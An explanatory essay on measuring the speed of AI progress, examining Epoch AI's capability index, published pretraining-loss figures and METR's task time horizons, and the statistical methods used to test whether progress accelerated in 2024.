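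The method distorts the index if it estimates the benchmarks' slopes wrongly. Its penalty on extreme values pulls the slopes toward zero. When Lewis removes the penalty, the newer benchmarks' slopes are about twice those of the older ones, instead of 1.5 times. If two is the right ratio, the usual method overstates recent gains by about a third relative to earlier ones. That is a serious error, but it would explain only part of the near-doubling in the speed of progress that Epoch AI dates to 2024. A change in what the tests measure could explain more of it, but nobody has shown how much.

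Changing the scale can also make the same record look very different. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores (*C*) predict a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time, and they fitted a formula to convert scores into horizons: horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58). The table applies the formula to four models whose scores happen to be almost evenly spaced.

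| Model | Capability | Gain | Predicted time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | | 1.8 minutes | |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0.37 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 0.39 | 30 minutes | 23 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 0.35 | 108 minutes | 78 minutes |

If we plot the models in order, their capability scores form nearly a straight line, while the minutes curve steeply upward. The last of the three steps is the smallest in capability and by far the largest in minutes. Both columns contain the same information, so the curve in minutes can't by itself be evidence that AI is accelerating.

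Some comparisons of speed still hold however we space the scores. If one company takes a year to raise its best model's score from 140 to 150 on the index, and another takes six months, the second company was faster. Lewis also accepts that we can often put gaps in rough order. The United States is less democratic than Iceland, but the gap between the United States and North Korea is obviously much bigger. Similarly, a very large change in the speed of AI progress should be visible on any sensible scale, but whether it rose by 20% depends heavily on the scale.

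### The case for trusting the scale

According to Lewis, who disagrees with Epoch AI's position, Epoch AI maintains that the ECI is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are, and that a change in its slope means a real change in the speed of progress. Lewis says Epoch AI also accepts that other things we care about may not rise in step with ECI points.

The strongest support for this comes from outside the tests. Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that Meta trained in the same way but with different amounts of computing power. They expected capability to rise linearly with the logarithm of computing power, and their estimates for models in general do appear to follow that pattern. Judging by the slopes they fitted for three families, a tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly 7 to 11 ECI points. This gives a point a meaning that doesn't depend on how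 people write benchmarks, just as the freezing and boiling of water give meaning to a degree. But three families is a small sample, and the estimates differ considerably.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether their method could detect an acceleration. They simulated scores for models that suddenly start improving twice as fast, and with moderate noise the method detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The difficulty of the tests rose steadily in all these simulations, so the results don't address Lewis's worry that the tests themselves changed.

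The other defense is that different measures agree. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in three of the four measures it tried. Lewis replies that these three may share a fault, since each joins older, less sharp tests to newer, sharper ones. The fourth, WeirdML, is a single test with a fairly low slope. Epoch AI's explanation for the exception is that developers hadn't focused their training on WeirdML's unusual conditions.

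Both explanations fit the WeirdML results. More results for old models on new tests and new models on old tests would help distinguish them, by showing whether the two kinds of test measure the same ability. For now, the ECI is good evidence that recent models are much better than older ones and reasonable evidence that progress sped up in 2024. The size of the speed-up is much less certain than the margins of error suggest, because those margins don't include uncertainty about the curve or the choice of tests.

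### Pretraining loss

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a measure that doesn't use benchmarks. Language models are first trained to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers kept out of the training data. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

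In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports language models' losses on part of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the best recent models about 0.76, so the typical probability they gave to the right token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. He published the figures because he wants AI companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they wouldn't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

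Loss avoids several of the problems above. OpenAI can use the same text for every model, so nobody has to join old tests to new ones, and Pachocki expects loss to stay informative long after today's benchmarks saturate. But a fall of 0.1 doesn't always mean the same improvement in what a model can do. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, ever smaller falls in loss will correspond to ever larger gains in intelligence. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which can be measured exactly and is related to intelligence, although someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent.

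Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in reply to Pachocki, and the Chinese outlet 机器之心 lists many of the values in his charts in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

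| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies use different text and different units, so we can't compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's, only the shapes of their curves.)

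From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. These models differ mainly in what OpenAI did after pretraining, especially in training o1 and o3 to reason at length. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower on the AECI. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one.

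Even among recent models, a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed rise in the AECI. Between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the AECI rose by 4.8 points.

OpenAI's pretraining losses bend much more sharply than any benchmark index. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to them and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to AI's help with its own development.

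The blogger Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of this curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text. He also mentions a separate concern, that OpenAI changed the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a text into 1,000 tokens and the new one cuts it into 900 longer ones. If two models predict the whole text equally well, with a total loss of 900, the older model has a loss of 0.9 per token and the newer one 1.0. The newer model looks worse only because each of its tokens contains more text.

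If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its curve understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes the later drop look steeper. But a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't have caused a drop that began in 2026. The choice of text could matter more. OpenAI warns that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. If its newest models learned from much more code than earlier ones, their loss could fall faster on code than on other text. Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, since they come from a different company and different text. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. So the bend is probably not just a product of OpenAI's test, though the test may explain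 how large it is.

According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching change in early 2026, which is harder to explain. Three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long answers to reason step by step. This skill raises scores on both indexes, which let models write at length, but loss doesn't measure it. If OpenAI's models improved mostly in this skill before 2026 and mostly in prediction afterwards, their benchmark scores could have risen steadily while their loss stayed nearly flat and then dropped. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the progress from GPT-4o to o3. It would also mean that the bend in loss reflects a change in where OpenAI's progress came from, not a sevenfold increase in how fast its models improved overall.

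## Measuring the length of tasks AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. This unit is more familiar than index points or units of pretraining loss, which mean little to most people. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea and found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR thought this made sense because AI systems often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

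### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's January 2026 set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR times the tasks by paying skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so if three people finish in 20, 40 and 80 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task counts as 40 minutes long. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR used an expert's estimate.

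The people doing the tasks have never seen the project before, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

Each model then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

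P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and α is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As in the ECI formula, σ is the logistic function. METR measures difficulty by the time people take, while the ECI estimates it from the models' scores.

For example, a model might try ten tasks at each of five lengths, six times per task, which gives 60 runs per length.

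| Human time | Successful runs out of 60 | Actual success rate | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 57 | 95% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 47 | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 31 | 52% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 12 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5% | 6% |

With base-2 logarithms, the best fit has a horizon of one hour and a slope of about 0.7, so each doubling of a task's length roughly halves the odds of success. The odds are even on a one-hour task, 1 to 2 on a two-hour task and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task. On a 15-minute task they are 4 to 1, an 80% chance of success. This model therefore has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

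METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Suppose a new model does as well on tasks of up to an hour, but succeeds in 24 runs instead of 12 on the four-hour tasks and in 12 instead of 3 on the 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon rises to about 108 minutes. But its curve is flatter, so its 80% horizon falls slightly, to about 14 minutes, even though it did no worse on short tasks.

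A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

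The more likely explanation for this pattern is that each model can do some two-hour tasks and not others. Technical faults could also produce it if they affected many runs at once, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found that two runs from the same batch both succeeded about as often as two runs from different batches (a difference of −4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −18 to +9).

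A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is sometimes taken to mean that a model can work alone for two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a series of small tasks as one long task, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row still counts as a one-hour task.

### The trend since 2019

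To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Suppose four models come out four months apart, with horizons of 15, 28, 65 and 120 minutes. The best line through them rises by about 1.02 doublings every four months, so the doubling time is just under four months. Progress accelerates on this scale only if the doubling time gets shorter.

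In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

METR (2026) revised the task set in January 2026 because it had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured.

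| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, old and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold, 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold, 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold, 17-fold |

(For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR kept the estimates from the old tasks, so the new figure for 2019 onward mixes the two sets.)

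With either set of tasks, the doubling time for models released since 2024 is roughly half the long-run figure, which would be an acceleration even on a logarithmic scale. Some people say the horizon doubles every seven months and others say every four because the first figure covers the years since 2019, while the second is close to the 131-day doubling time for models released since 2023.

But the table also shows that the rate depends on the tasks. On the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. So the change from 165 to 131 days isn't evidence that AI sped up, though the old tasks already showed a difference between the long-run and recent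 rates.

### At the edge of what the tasks can measure

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about 5 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January she expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks.

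Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end is the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5. This doesn't mean the two models might be equally good, because they did the same tasks, and an error in the human times would tend to shift both horizons in the same direction. But as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, it is hard to know how much better Opus 4.6 is, so the apparent acceleration of those few months could be a statistical artifact.

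The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of eight-hour tasks and METR has no longer ones. The odds of success are 9 to 1 at eight hours, and we have to guess how fast they fall as tasks get longer. The 50% point would be 72 hours if each doubling of length halves the odds, but 24 hours if each doubling cuts them to a quarter.

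Small choices in the analysis matter more for the same reason. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the fit. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's horizon at roughly 16 hours. METR warned at the time that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The estimate is good evidence that Mythos Preview could do very long programming tasks, but the chart could no longer show how fast the best models were improving.

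On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

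That is very fast progress, but it doesn't show that the doubling time was still getting shorter. The models also did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on programming. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How errors affect the doubling time

METR's doubling time is much more certain than any single model's horizon. On the original tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2019 ran from 162 to 223 days. The interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, a more than elevenfold range.

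This is possible because the trend covers about ten doublings, one every seven months for six years. If we drew the line through only the first and last models and got the last one's task length wrong by a factor of two, that would add or remove one doubling. The estimated doubling time would then be about 6.4 or 7.8 months instead of 7.

The same mistake distorts the estimated doubling time much more over a short period, so a recent acceleration is much easier to get wrong than the long-run rate. For example, a year at one doubling every three months has only four doublings. If an error changes that count to three or five, the estimated doubling time becomes 4 months or 2.4 months.

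Errors in the human times affect the doubling time only if they change with the length of the task. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that contractors took much longer than the code's regular maintainers. If outsiders take three times as long on every task, every horizon is three times too long, but the doubling time is still correct.

If the overestimates instead get worse as tasks get longer, a tenfold rise in recorded time might really be a 6.3-fold rise. Each recorded doubling would then be only 0.8 of a real one, and a doubling time of 131 days should be 164 days.

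This could be a problem for the longest tasks. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high, the newest models will seem to have improved faster than they did. But overestimates for such long tasks can't explain an acceleration in 2024, because OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of only about 40 minutes that December, by Lee's figures.

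Even the testing software affects a model's measured horizon. METR ran five models on the original tasks with both its old software and its replacement. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These changes are within the margins of error, but they are large enough to change which of two similar models ranks higher.

The exact shape of the success curve seems to matter less for the trend. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still give an exponential trend. The shape of the trend itself is much harder to determine. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four different trends to the revised data. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

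### Why a tenfold rise isn't always the same step

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with results from 26 models on the 228 tasks. They fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, using the same curve for every model. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, then, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is not much harder for a model than one that takes 3 minutes.

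To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They fitted the curve to four groups, predicted the models' success on the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. Their estimates beat the straight-line version on all twelve scores they calculated. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era.

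So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models' ability improves steadily, their horizons should rise quickly as they pass through the flat stretch. The best models were passing through it at about the time the trend seems to bend. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024.

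This isn't a good explanation for the bend, because METR's straight-line formula cuts through the flat stretch and its horizons mostly don't follow it. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score, which they rescaled and compared with METR's published horizons. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. The corrected horizons didn't match METR's as closely.

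METR's chart therefore seems to be a good measure of how able models are at its tasks, even though the labels in minutes are misleading in places. If the chart bends, the ability scores bend too, so the flat stretch probably didn't cause it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either. (Whether equal steps in ability are equal amounts of progress is the same problem as with index points.)

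Longer tasks could bring the problem back. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If difficulty levels off again at, say, one to two weeks, a small improvement in models could look like a large one. METR's new, longer tasks need the same check before anyone treats a jump in the horizon as a large improvement.

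### The join between short and long tasks

METR had to combine several sets of tasks because no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes one set of 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and another, RE-Bench, of research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. The earliest models' horizons depend almost entirely on the short tasks, and the newest models' horizons depend mostly on the long ones.

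Gregory Lewis's objection to joining less sharp tests to sharper ones applies here too. Joining two sets of tasks can also create a bend in the trend if human time relates differently to difficulty in each set. Suppose models' ability rises by one unit every year, and each doubling of human time makes a task one unit harder among the short tasks but only half a unit harder among the long ones.

| Year | Ability | Time horizon | Growth since the year before |
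|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.5 seconds | |
| 1 | 1 | 15 seconds | 2-fold |
| 2 | 2 | 30 seconds | 2-fold |
| 3 | 3 | 2 minutes | 4-fold |
| 4 | 4 | 8 minutes | 4-fold |

The doubling time for task length halves when the model moves on to the long tasks, even though its ability doesn't improve any faster. Something like this is plausible, because writing one line of code is a different kind of work from spending a day finding a bug in a large program.

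The timing doesn't fit very well, though. By Lee's figures, GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 reached about 4 minutes in March 2023. The best models' horizons had therefore passed the length of the short tasks about a year before the trend seems to bend. Kwa and colleagues also fitted the trend from 2023 to 2025 without the short tasks, and it agreed with the trend since 2019. If the join distorted the chart badly, the two trends should have differed.

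The speed-up also appears among models that could all finish tasks much longer than the short ones. METR ran three OpenAI models on the revised tasks with the same software.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doublings since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 minutes | 0.8 in 14 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 116 minutes | 4.3 in 11 months |

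Three models is a very small sample, and if GPT-4o was weak for its release date, the contrast overstates the speedup. But the join at 30 seconds can't easily explain why OpenAI's models improved so much faster after GPT-4o than before it.

Lewis's point about sharpness is harder to rule out. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores don't test it, because their method assumes that every task separates models equally sharply. There could also be more joins among the longer tasks, which come from two collections.

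The best check would be to run the early models on the revised tasks, but some of those models are no longer publicly available. Testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would also require major changes to the software that lets models use tools. The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 is therefore strongest for models from GPT-4 onward, which leaves only about a year of the earlier, slower trend for comparison.

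## Testing whether a trend has bent upward

If a chart of AI scores seems to bend in 2024, the cause could be a real change of speed, a few lucky scores or the date at which the chart begins. Researchers can separate these possibilities better if they take the same steps in the same order:

1. Choose which models count.
2. Fix the baseline period, the stretch of earlier progress that sets the normal speed.
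3. Fit a straight line to the scores, along with rival curves that accelerate.
4. Run an out-of-sample test, which compares how well the curves predict scores that played no part in fitting them.
5. Leave out some of the scores and repeat, in case one or two models decide the result.

The first two steps should come before anyone looks at the results, since it's easy to find a starting date or a set of models that produces a bend.

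Many researchers count only record-setters, the models that beat every earlier model when they came out. These follow the frontier closely, but tiny score differences can decide which models count as record-setters. In the data for Epoch AI's first estimate of the 2024 acceleration, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, below the 154.0 of Google's slightly older Gemini 3 Pro. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the re-estimated scores put GPT-5.2 ahead, at 153.3 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. Counting all the main releases depends less on such small differences, but it gives more data points to companies that release models more often.

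### Eight scores without errors

Suppose the best model's score on some index, recorded every six months, goes 100, 104, 108, 112, 116, 124, 132, 140. The score rises by 8 points a year up to the fifth reading and by 16 points a year after it.

The best-fitting straight line through all eight scores rises by 11.2 points a year. The first score is 2.7 points above this line, the fifth is 3.8 below it and the last is 3.3 above it. This pattern of above, below, then above again is the usual sign of an upward bend. The line still accounts for 97% of the variation in the scores, so a close fit is poor evidence that a trend is straight.

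One alternative to a straight line is a line with a single breakpoint, the date when its slope changes. Another is a quadratic curve, whose slope rises by the same amount every year.

| Curve | Typical miss on the eight scores | Forecast one year later | Forecast two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.3 points | 148 | 159 |
| Line with one breakpoint | 0 | 156 | 172 |
| Quadratic | 0.7 points | 160 | 183 |

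The broken line and the quadratic give similar values for past dates, but their forecasts for two years ahead differ by 11 points. A broken line always fits past scores at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is a broken line with two equal slopes. So the curves should be compared on scores that weren't used to fit them.

We can test each curve by fitting it to the first five scores and predicting the sixth. We then add the actual sixth score to the data and repeat. Statisticians call this an expanding window.

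| Scores used | Next score | Straight-line forecast | Broken-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 124 | 120 | 120 |
| First 6 | 132 | 126.7 | 132 or more |
| First 7 | 140 | 134.3 | 140 |

The straight line predicts too little every time. The broken line misses the bend when it happens, as any curve fitted to the first five scores should. After six scores, its forecast is still uncertain. A bend at the fifth score and a sharper bend three months later both fit perfectly, but the first leads to a forecast of 132 and the second to 136. We need two scores after the bend to tell when it happened and how sharp it was.

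### The same scores with errors

Real scores contain errors. If we shift each of the eight up or down by 1 to 3 points, they might become 101, 101, 110, 115, 114, 123, 135 and 137.

A line with a bend at the fifth score still comes close to the truth, rising 8.2 points a year before the bend and 15.0 after. But by a standard test, errors alone would produce a slope change this large about 12% of the time. The out-of-sample test now favors the wrong curve, the straight line. Fitted to the first seven scores, the straight line predicts 135.6 for the eighth and the bent line predicts 143.3. The actual score is 137.

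The estimate changes a lot when a single score is removed. With all eight scores, the speed rises by 6.8 points a year at the bend. Removing the fifth score lowers that estimate to 3.3, and removing the eighth instead raises it to 10.8.

A test on eight scores would often miss a real acceleration. If errors are typically about 3 points, the 95% interval around a true rise of 8 points a year runs from roughly 1 to 15. We would detect a doubling of speed only a little more than half the time, even if we knew in advance when it happened and how large the errors were. A negative result from such a short record is therefore weak evidence against acceleration.

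### Why searching for the best date causes false alarms

Nobody knows in advance when a trend bent, so researchers try many dates and keep the one that fits best. This makes ordinary significance tests too lenient. For a date chosen beforehand, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no bend. Testing ten unrelated dates raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 40%. Tests of neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

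The usual correction is to measure how strong a bend the same search finds in data that has none. A researcher fits one straight line to the real scores and generates thousands of artificial series from it, with errors like the real ones. The researcher then runs the search on each artificial series to find its best breakpoint. If the real bend is stronger than 95% of the bends found this way, errors alone are an unlikely explanation. This procedure is a kind of bootstrap. *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (2018) checks several versions of it on simulated data, with 1,000 artificial series for each case.

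*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgment about experiments with that of human experts, shows how much the correction can matter. For each possible date with at least three models on each side, it fits separate lines before and after. It then calculates an F-statistic, which measures how much the separate lines reduce the errors compared with a single line. On one of its two measures, the trend changed in December 2025. The other measure's F-statistic peaked on the same date, at 7.2. If that fit used 14 models, for example, an ordinary test would give about a 1% chance of a value that high if the trend hadn't changed. The bootstrap gave a 12% chance, and *TasteVal* keeps the single line for that measure.

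### The first estimate of the 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI used a search like this for its first estimate of the acceleration in ECI scores. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which were record-setters. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and required the two lines to meet. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year on 8 April 2024. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

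Epoch AI compared the broken line with the straight line using the AIC and the BIC, two standard measures that account for the broken line's extra flexibility. Both scores fall as the fit improves and rise with each additional number estimated from the data, so lower is better. The broken line scored 43.6 on the AIC and 47.0 on the BIC, while the straight line scored 48.8 and 50.4.

Epoch AI counted the date of the bend as one estimated number, which is probably too few for a date picked from 5,000 candidates. Counting it as two would shrink the broken line's BIC advantage from 3.4 to about 0.6, so this comparison alone is only moderate evidence for a bend.

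Epoch AI also made 2,000 new data sets by drawing models at random from the real one, so some models appeared more than once and others not at all. The broken line scored better than the straight one on the AIC in 90% of them and on the BIC in about 80%. These results suggest that the bend doesn't depend on one or two models. But they can't show how often a straight trend would produce a similar bend, which would require artificial data generated from a straight trend. The 90% intervals were wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later speed to the earlier one, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

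Starting the baseline just over three months later more than halves its speed. The first four record-setters came out between December 2021 and March 2022, and their scores rose from 104 to 119. These scores are very uncertain, with intervals 18 to 33 points wide. The record rose by 9.9 points a year from the first of the four, DeepMind's Gopher, to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, but by only 4.2 points a year if we start from the last, GPT-3.5.

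This makes the "almost twice as fast" estimate much less certain than the bend itself. It can't explain the acceleration, because leaving out the early models makes the slow period even slower. Epoch AI also says its conclusions don't change much without the models from before 2023.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is a more thorough test. It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from the programming test WeirdML.

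For each measure, Epoch AI selected the data in four ways. The first used models that set a record, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, either holding it level between records or drawing a line from each record to the next. Drawing a line prevents a company from seeming to speed up just because it releases the same improvement in smaller pieces. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

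Epoch AI then fitted eight curves, where *t* is time and the other letters are numbers to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | two straight lines | constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one breakpoint | one or two straight pieces | changes once, if at all |
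| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | keeps rising |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | rises toward infinity at the date *t*₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding windows. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It looked at errors over several periods but decided beforehand that six months would be the main one, which removes one opportunity to pick a flattering result afterwards.

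Finally, Epoch AI left out each observation in turn, or each block of 10% of the days for the daily versions. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a list of best-performing curves. Epoch AI calls this method approximate, not a formal significance test.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each of these measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

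The curve that did best has a separate line for reasoning models, a choice that relied partly on hindsight. Nobody could have drawn that line in June 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet. By 2026, Epoch AI knew these models had succeeded, and it might not have tried the split if they had failed. The finding of acceleration doesn't depend on the split, since curves that ignore the type of model also did well.

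The three positive results are also not fully independent of each other. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, a school competition, all of which are also included in the ECI. The measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which Epoch AI says companies have deliberately targeted. The study is therefore strong evidence of acceleration in those subjects but tells us little about others.

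### One change of speed or continuing acceleration

After a trend bends upward, progress can continue at the new, faster rate, or the rate can keep rising. Both are accelerations compared with the years before the bend, but only the second implies that progress will be faster next year than this year.

So far the ECI looks like the first case. Epoch AI's data from September 2026 include 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They lie close to a line that rises by 14 points a year. To check for further acceleration, we can split the period at GPT-5, which came out near the middle. The record rose by 14.8 points a year before GPT-5 and by 14.9 after it.

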